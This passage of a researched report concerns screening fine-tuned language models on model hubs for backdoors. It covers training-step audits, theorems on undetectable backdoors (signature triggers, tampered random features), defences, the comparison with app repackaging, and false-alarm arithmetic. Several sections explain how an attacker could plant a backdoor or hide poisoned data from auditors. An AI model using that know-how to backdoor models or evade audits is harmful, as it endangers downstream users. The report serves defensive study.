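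Checking a step was up to three times as fast as training it, so checking every step would add at least a third to the cost of training. An auditor can save computing by choosing steps at random. If the auditor checks a share $c$ of the steps and $k$ of them are poisoned, the chance of checking at least one poisoned step is

$$
1 - (1-c)^k .
$$

Checking 10% of the steps would add only about 3% to the cost. The chance of checking at least one poisoned step would be 88% if there were 20 and 10% if there were only one.

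The auditor has to follow the training as it happens or get the weights saved before and after each step. For Qwen3.8-27B, each set of weights takes up 54 gigabytes, so 1,000 steps would require about 54 terabytes. Few hobbyists would keep that much data, and a hub couldn't reconstruct the intermediate weights from the finished model.

Seddik and colleagues mention other limits. The auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer, because different machines round differently. The method also works poorly with LoRA, which normally leaves the last matrix unchanged. That excludes many of the derivatives on public hubs. The team hasn't tested the method on larger models either.

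### A correctly signed backdoor

Suppose a stranger fine-tunes Qwen3.8-27B on 100,000 questions about French tax law plus 500 poisoned examples. The stranger signs the model, uses an honest account name and declares the true base model. The table shows what each record would reveal.

| Record | What a checker finds | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| The hub's hash | The download matches the upload | None |
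| Signature | Valid, from the stranger's account | None |
| Account name | Not an imitation of anyone | None |
| Base-model field | Qwen3.8-27B, and a lineage test agrees | None, but an auditor knows which model to subtract |
| Bill of materials | The tax questions, without the poisoned examples | None, unless someone can prove the omission |
| Attestation by the stranger | The same incomplete list | None |
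| Attestation by a trusted training service | The exact data, including the poisoned examples | An auditor can search the data |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps, poison hidden | Some steps may not match the declared batches | May expose the false recipe |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps, poison declared | Every step matches | None, but an auditor can search the data |

With the last three records, the stranger must either hide the poisoned examples and risk a mismatch, or hand them over for inspection. Neither choice is certain to expose the backdoor. If the 500 poisoned examples were spread evenly, every second batch of 100 would contain one, or 1% of that batch. Seddik and colleagues tested no share below 10%. A smaller share might still be detectable, since honest repeats on the same hardware should differ very little.

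If the stranger hands over all the data, an auditor has to find 500 bad examples among 100,500. A repeated nonsense phrase would be easy to find, but slightly wrong answers about one kind of tax relief would look like ordinary mistakes, and the auditor might need a tax lawyer to notice them.

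## Can a backdoor be hidden from every test?

Researchers have proved that, for some simple kinds of model, an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient test if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proofs don't cover a language model fine-tuned from a known base model. For those models, researchers have shown only that an attacker can evade existing tests.

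### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to get any application approved by changing a few digits, and it sells those changes to applicants. The bank wants to test the model for such a backdoor.

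A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the gap

$$
\bigl|\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{backdoored}) - \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{honestly trained})\bigr|
$$

is negligible. The first term is the share of backdoored models the test catches, and the second is its false-positive rate. A detector that caught 90% of backdoored models and flagged 1% of clean ones would have a gap of 0.89.

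Both "efficient" and "negligible" depend on a security parameter $n$, which is roughly the length of the secret key. An efficient test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A negligible gap shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other inverse power of $n$. The definition still allows a slow test, such as trying all $2^{256}$ possible keys, to find the backdoor, but nobody could finish such a test.

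"Honestly trained" means trained with a particular procedure that the tester knows. A hub usually doesn't know how an uploader trained a model, so its task is harder than the bank's.

### A trigger that only the attacker can make

One of the paper's two main theorems concerns testers who can send a model any input but can't see its weights. It applies to any model and uses a digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to sign model files. The attacker keeps the private key and builds the matching public key into the model. Each input consists of some content $w$, a bit $y$ and space for a signature $\sigma$. If $h$ is the original model, the backdoored one is

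$$
\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

The attacker can sign any input and choose the answer through $y$. Everyone else gets the original model's answers unless they forge a signature. Even a tester who can query the original model for comparison has no efficient way to find an input on which the two models disagree.

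Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find a triggered input either, because the public key can check signatures but not make them. Collecting other people's triggered inputs doesn't help produce new ones. A scanner that searches for the trigger would therefore fail against this backdoor, however much it was improved. But a tester who reads the weights may notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide.

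They also show that further training may not remove a backdoor. An attacker can combine three copies of a network and use the majority output. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the majority output stays the same. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the output, so it leaves this network unchanged. However, three identical copies would be easy to spot in the weights.

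### Tampering with the random numbers

The other theorem concerns testers who see everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers a much narrower class of models, called random Fourier features, which have one hidden layer of cosines:

$$
h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr)\right).
$$

The honest procedure draws the numbers in each $g_i$ at random from a normal distribution, then trains only the weights $w_i$.

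The attacker follows this procedure on the prescribed data but cheats when drawing the random numbers. They pick a secret list of numbers $s$ and draw each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. To trigger the backdoor, they add $s$ to the input. Suppose $g_i \cdot x + b_i$ is 0.1 and $g_i \cdot s$ is 2.5. Adding $s$ changes the cosine from $\cos(0.2\pi) \approx 0.81$ to $\cos(5.2\pi) \approx -0.81$. Every cosine changes sign, so the model's decision flips.

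To a tester who doesn't know $s$, the $g_i$ look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient test able to distinguish the $g_i$ from random numbers would also solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Any such backdoor detector would therefore be a breakthrough in codebreaking.

Repeating the training wouldn't expose this attacker, because the attacker ran the declared steps on the declared data. An auditor would also have to supply the random numbers or check that they were honestly drawn. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to get $s$, and then trigger the backdoor on any input. The signature version doesn't have this weakness.

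### Do the assumptions still hold?

The signature theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, so an attacker could still build the backdoor with an unaffected signature scheme. Breaking one scheme doesn't refute the theorem, which only requires that some one-way function exists.

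The random-features theorem assumes that at least one of two lattice problems is hard even for quantum computers. The problems are estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector and finding a set of short vectors that point in independent directions. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack works only on lattices with a special algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for their security. The theorem relies on hardness for arbitrary lattices, so its assumption still stands.

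Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. It relies on a separate assumption, that a hidden pattern in random data is hard to find, which the lattice attack doesn't address.

### What carries over to a fine-tune

An auditor of a derivative usually has the weights of both the derivative and its base model, while the signature theorem applies only to testers who can query the two models but not see their weights. In a fine-tune of a clean base, any signature check would have to be somewhere in the weight difference. An auditor who recognised it could reject the model without finding a triggered input. Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscating the check, but concluded that the best-known kind of obfuscation doesn't guarantee that the backdoor would be undetectable to someone who sees the weights.

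The random-features theorem doesn't transfer directly to fine-tunes either, because its attacker draws the hidden layer from scratch, while a fine-tune starts from weights that someone else has published. Fine-tuning still involves some randomness, such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of one of a LoRA's two matrices, but the theorem doesn't show that a backdoor could be hidden there. If the attacker published the base model, though, comparing the fine-tune with it wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because both models would contain it.

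Proving that a fine-tune's backdoor is undetectable requires showing that no efficient test can distinguish the pair (base, backdoored fine-tune) from the pair (base, honest fine-tune). Neither theorem shows this for language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues extended the cryptographic approach in 2024 by writing a trigger check directly into the weights. Hiding the trigger this way does not guarantee that the check itself is hidden from an auditor who also has the base model.

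The experiments on fine-tuned language models support a weaker conclusion. Every comparison method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested failed against at least one evasion, but an auditor who learns of an evasion may be able to repair the method, for instance by putting shuffled hidden units back in order. A proof of undetectability would rule out such repairs and any efficient test invented later.

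The difference matters to a hub mainly when it is deciding whether to fund better detectors. An attacker today has little need for cryptography if ordinary training tricks already evade the available tests.

### Backdoors that enter through training data

Kaneko shows that a common kind of backdoor, installed by training a model on labelled examples, can't have a cryptographically protected trigger. The attacker labels the examples using a rule for which inputs are triggers. If the trained model follows that rule on new inputs, the rule can be learned from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and reacts to 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy should have about the same error rates. If no efficient method can learn the rule, the attacker's training can't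 learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key was spread over the whole input, so that recovering it meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

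Two premises limit the result's use on a hub. The rule must enter the model only through the labels, whereas someone who uploads a model can also edit the weights by hand or design special training inputs. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor rarely has before anyone has downloaded the model. After an attack is discovered, a hub could use the recorded triggers to build a filter that blocks new ones. Kaneko's proof covers this kind of reconstruction but doesn't show that an auditor can detect the backdoor in the first place.

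### Catching the trigger as it arrives

The 2022 results rule out a general test of the model alone, so *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) also gives the defender an input to examine. In the paper's game, the attacker first chooses a function $f$, which outputs 0 or 1, from a known class. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the same class. This function must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

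Access to the base model doesn't make this game trivial, because $f$ corresponds to the fine-tune as it would have been without the backdoor, and nobody but the attacker has that model.

A defender with unlimited computing time can almost always win if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is by the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers.

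The defender relearns the function from the suspect model's outputs. Suppose the backdoor changes the output on one input in a million and the function class has VC dimension 100. The defender uses the suspect model to label 200,000 random inputs, then predicts the correct output for the input under examination from those labels. About 82% of such samples contain no changed outputs, and predictions from these clean samples are wrong at most about 0.05% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes the majority prediction. If it differs from the suspect model's output, the input is probably a trigger.

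The average error applies to the trigger only because the trigger was picked at random. Real attackers choose their triggers and would look for an input on which the relearned function was likely to be wrong, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists for any class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For some classes, defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree processes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million goes through 30 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to sit at the end of such a long path, so the defender can check an input by counting the questions it goes through.

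If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for small logic circuits in general. The attacker can scramble a clean circuit and a backdoored one so thoroughly that they look alike. In 2021, researchers built such an obfuscator, whose security rests on well-studied assumptions. Anthropic's December statement doesn't name the weakened schemes, so it is unclear whether those assumptions are affected.

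Neural networks can compute anything these circuits can, so this result rules out a defence that works for every possible network, but not one that works only for networks produced by ordinary fine-tuning. Christiano and colleagues think their scrambled circuits are unlikely to arise from normal training, and a hand-built one might look very strange next to a base model. They also point out that a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily find the trigger, which is a reason to ask for records of how a model was made.

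Like any monitor, this kind of defence works only while someone is using the model, so a hub couldn't use it to approve a file before download.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor that no test can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

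They start from an old method for correcting a faulty program without learning which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 37 + 45, a user picks a random number, say 68, and asks the program for 37 + 68 and 45 − 68. If it answers correctly, the results are 5 and 77. The user then asks for 5 + 77 and gets 82, the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times, with a new random number each time, the most common answer will be right at least 99% of the time.

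The same idea can protect a model's user from a backdoor. The attacker may have corrupted the answer to one particular question, but the defender asks other, random questions and works out the answer from the model's responses. The defender doesn't need to see the weights, but the model has to be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check.

The method works only when the correct answers follow a pattern that links them to one another, as they do in addition. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removal works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. Some of their methods produce a whole clean model, while others use less computation but give a clean answer to only one question at a time.

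Adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers is simpler than the 2024 method and needs no formula, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting all the inputs near the target. The 2024 method spreads its random questions over all ordinary inputs, so an attacker would have to corrupt many of them, which would make the model visibly inaccurate.

For free text, there is no known rule for deriving the answer to one question, such as one about French tax law, from the answers to random questions about other things. Merging a suspect model with clean ones can also remove a backdoor without detecting it, but there is no proof that the backdoor is gone.

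## Where does the comparison with app repackaging break down?

App stores and model hubs face the same kind of fraud, in which a stranger alters a popular work and republishes it. Copies spread in similar ways, and a checker can look for them in similar places. The two problems differ in what counts as suspicious, how easily an analyst can confirm a suspicion, and what happens after someone downloads a bad copy. Some of these differences are inherent to models, while others could disappear if hubs and software makers changed their practices.

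### Where the comparison holds

In both cases, a few popular works attract most of the copying. Merlo and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that 77% of the 50 most popular free apps on Google Play had plagiarised versions in other stores. On Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 150,000 derivatives.

A trusted original is easier to find for a model than for an app. An app's original is often in another store, and an investigator with two similar apps may not know which came first. The usual clue is the compile time, but Li and colleagues warn that malware writers can fake it. The publisher of a base model normally announces it and uploads it to the same hub as the derivatives. If an uploader leaves the base-model field empty, an investigator can run a lineage test against a short list of well-known candidates.

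Model distribution is also more centralised than app distribution. Android apps come from dozens of stores, and the leading store varies by country. In China in 2019, Tencent's store was the largest, with up to 25.5% of the market, and Google Play ranked tenth. Merlo and colleagues conclude that a complete defence would need a detector at every store and on every phone. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models and could check them on its own servers, though copies also circulate on Ollama and ModelScope.

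### Similarity is normal among models

Li and colleagues count two apps as a repackaged pair if they share at least 80% of their code and have different signers. An equivalent rule for weights would flag almost every honest fine-tune. Nous-Hermes, for example, is an ordinary fine-tune of Llama 2 by another group, and its weights are almost identical to the original's.

Publishers of open-weight models generally expect others to build on their models, so copying isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and a more accurate similarity measure wouldn't change that. Open-source apps are the closest parallel, since their developers also allow others to publish altered versions.

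Similarity is still useful for testing an uploader's claims. When an uploader presents a model as a copy of another, a poor match is a warning sign, whereas for apps the warning sign is a close match with someone else's work.

### Analysts can read code but not weights

Free tools can usually convert most of an Android app's compiled code into Java source code. An analyst who isolates a repackager's additions can therefore see which server they contact, which number they text and under what conditions, and a second analyst can check the same lines.

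There is no agreed way to interpret a difference between two models' weights. Even the best comparison methods produce lists of words that an auditor has to interpret, and a clean model's list can look suspicious too.

Attackers can make app code hard to read too. Li and colleagues cite tests in which disguised code defeated most detectors that inspect an app without running it. But an analyst can still run the app and force it down a branch it would normally skip, because the code marks every branch. A backdoored model behaves as if it had a branch, but nothing in the weights marks where that branch is.

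No one has shown that this limit is permanent. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable don't cover cases where the auditor has both the fine-tuned model and its clean base, and methods of interpreting weights are still improving. For now, though, a suspicious weight difference only gives an auditor a reason to run more tests, whereas suspicious code can be enough to show that an app is malicious.

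### Permissions belong to the program that runs the model

An Android app's manifest lists the permissions the app needs, such as access to contacts or text messages. The phone runs each app in a sandbox and blocks actions that need a permission the app doesn't have. A store can also use the list to spot a suspicious copy before reading any code, for example if a copy of a Sudoku game requests permission to send text messages and the original doesn't.

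Google also uses permissions to limit damage. Its scanner, Play Protect, may block an unverified app that requests permissions often abused for financial fraud, according to Google's help pages. Humphrey (2025) reported in *Google can now auto-disable permissions from risky Android apps* that Play Protect can also switch off the permissions of an app it flags as harmful.

Unlike apps, weights don't come with a list of permissions. The program running the model determines whether the model's text is displayed or carried out as a command. The poisoned templates that Düzgün found in timdedid's uploads therefore endangered only people who ran the model as an agent. A hub's operators can't tell how dangerous such a file is without knowing which tools each user will connect to the model.

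Software makers could close much of this gap. A program that runs agents can give each model only the tools it needs, ask the user before running risky commands, and keep the whole process in a sandbox. A model's page could also list the tools it was designed for, but the list would restrict the model only if the program enforced it.

Permissions can't prevent harm that comes from the answers themselves. A coding model that adds security holes, or a chat model that disparages one person, needs only the ability to answer. Apps have this problem on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues mention a study of Korean banking apps in which altered copies could redirect money transfers. A banking app needs to make transfers, so an altered copy's permissions would look normal. A model's entire function is to answer, so permissions can't control much more of the possible harm.

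### A hub can't recall a download

Other companies' security products on Android can only warn users about a harmful app, but Google can remove it. According to Google's *On-device protections*, Play Protect scans every app on a phone daily, whichever store it came from, for a total of 200 billion scans a day. It automatically removes the most harmful apps and disables less harmful ones, which the user can switch back on. When someone installs an app from outside Google Play, Play Protect also compares it with known malware and may ask to send unfamiliar code to Google for analysis. Users can turn Play Protect off.

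Hugging Face can act only on its own site. It can remove or disable content and suspend or close accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the hub's rules. Under the policy, malicious code and content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them are "subject to immediate action". A model trained to write insecure code might fall under this clause, but one trained to give slanted opinions probably wouldn't.

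Users can report a repository, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The discussion can warn other users while the hub investigates, but it also alerts the attacker.

Deleting a repository doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, which they can upload elsewhere. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that generate images of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised an archive and re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face. Those users knew what they were saving, but someone who merges or quantises a backdoored model might spread the backdoor without knowing it.

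A hub could still do more. Hugging Face maintains Transformers, a widely used library for loading models, and could have it check each file's hash against a list of withdrawn models. Users could switch the check off, but most people who download a backdoored model are victims and would want the warning. The check would catch only exact copies. A merged or requantised version would have a new hash, so the hub would also need lineage tests to find descendants.

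Hubs could therefore start warning users, but they generally can't force removal, because people can run open-weight models offline with software they control. Google can delete apps because its own software is built into the phone.

### Google now requires developers to identify themselves

Google's new verification rule is meant to stop people from publishing harmful apps anonymously (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). Developers must supply their legal name, address, email address and phone number, and possibly a government ID, according to Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*. They must also register each app.

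The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It began with seven stores, including Google Play and those of Samsung and Xiaomi. The Android Developers Blog (2025) had announced a broader plan that covered every app installed on a certified device in those countries.

Google will extend the rule worldwide from January 2027. It will start with the same seven stores and add every other source, including direct downloads from websites, over several months. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs.

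Certified Android devices, which ship with Google's services, enforce the rule themselves, so an attacker can't avoid it just by choosing another store. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites an estimate by F-Droid, an open-source app store, that these devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

The rule has exceptions. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing identification. Experienced users can install unregistered apps through a longer procedure that includes a 24-hour wait, according to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). They can also install them from a computer with a developer tool. The Keep Android Open campaign nevertheless says there is "no opt-out" and argues that the rule threatens open-source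 distribution.

A model hub could ask for the same information, which would make repeat attacks, like the quick return of the fake Qwen2 models, harder. A hub could also copy the hobbyist exception by limiting unverified uploaders to 50 downloads per model. Mir2k's two models would then have reached at most 100 downloads instead of 1,946, unless the attacker had opened more accounts or used a stolen identity.

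Requiring developers to verify their names might do more harm on model hubs than it does for apps. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and many of them convert or adapt other people's models. Some might stop if they had to give their names. A hub also has no counterpart to the certified phone, since an ordinary computer will run a model from any source. A verified name, like a signature, also doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors.

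### The arithmetic of screening

A false-positive rate of about 1% was tolerable for DroidMOSS, an early detector of repackaged apps, because about one in 11 of the apps it checked was repackaged. Confirmed backdoors in model weights are so rare that, at the same rate, most of the models flagged on a hub would probably be clean.

Suppose 100 of the 3,273,389 repositories that Düzgün counted were backdoored, and a test caught 90% of them while flagging 1% of clean models. The ratio of real to false alarms would be

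$$
\frac{100 \times 0.9}{3{,}273{,}289 \times 0.01} = \frac{90}{32{,}733} \approx \frac{1}{364}.
$$

Only one alarm in 365 would be real. The figure of 100 is an assumption, since nobody knows the true number.

Most of those alarms would come from models already on the hub. The hub has grown by about 2,500 repositories a day in 2026, which would produce 25 false alarms daily. If backdoors were equally rare among new uploads, reviewers would see a real one about every two weeks. They could handle the volume, but might start dismissing alarms after hundreds of false ones in a row.

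Testing only the 1.5% of repositories that receive nearly all downloads, about 49,100 at the November count, would cut the false alarms to 491. But if backdoored models were spread evenly across the hub, only one or two would be in this group, and still only one alarm in 365 would be real. The share of real alarms improves only if backdoored models are more common among popular ones, which is plausible because attackers want downloads. If 20 of the 100 backdoored models were in the group, the test would catch 18 of them, and one alarm in 28 would be real.

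Testing only the 200 most downloaded models would reduce the work further, with about two false alarms. Those models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads in Hugging Face's March figures, but a new derivative from an unknown uploader is unlikely to be among them. The hub would also have to rank models by downloads rather than likes, since theCUBE Research found only one repository among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked in 2026.

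A hub could instead test each model when it reaches 200 downloads. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of models have fewer than that, so the hub would test about 471,000 models and get about 4,700 false alarms. Both of Mir2k's models would have reached the threshold, but the fake Qwen2 model from March 2026 would not, because it had 108 downloads. If an attacker faked a high download count, the hub would only test the model sooner.

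Suppose a second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, and the hub investigates only models that fail both. False alarms fall to 1% of 32,733, or 327, while the number of backdoored models caught falls only from 90 to 81. About one in five of the models the hub investigates is then backdoored.

| What the hub tests | Backdoored models caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
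|---|---|---|---|
| Every model, one test | 90 | 32,733 | 1 in 365 |
| Every model, two independent tests | 81 | 327 | 1 in 5 |
| Every model, two tests that share many mistakes | 81 | 9,820 | 1 in 122 |
| Top 1.5%, one test | 18 | 491 | 1 in 28 |
| Top 1.5%, two independent tests | 16 | 5 | 3 in 4 |

The rows for the top 1.5% assume that 20 of the 100 backdoored models are in that group. In the third row, a clean model that fails the first test has a 30% chance of failing the second. This could easily happen if both tests examined the weight difference, because both might flag a clean but unusual fine-tune.

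A test of the model's answers is more likely to make different mistakes from a test of its weights, but it may also catch different backdoors. BAIT, for instance, could clear a model that writes insecure code even if a weight test had correctly flagged it. If the hub investigated only models that failed both tests, it would then miss far more backdoors than the table suggests. Investigating models that failed either test would catch more backdoors but raise nearly twice as many false alarms as using one test.

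The order of the tests affects the total computing time. If a faster test came first and flagged 32,823 models, one machine running BAIT would need about ten months to check them, compared with roughly 80 years for the whole hub.

For half of the alarms from a single test to be real, its false-positive rate would have to be about one in 36,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, researchers would have to run the test on about 109,000 clean models without a false alarm, and BAIT used 55.
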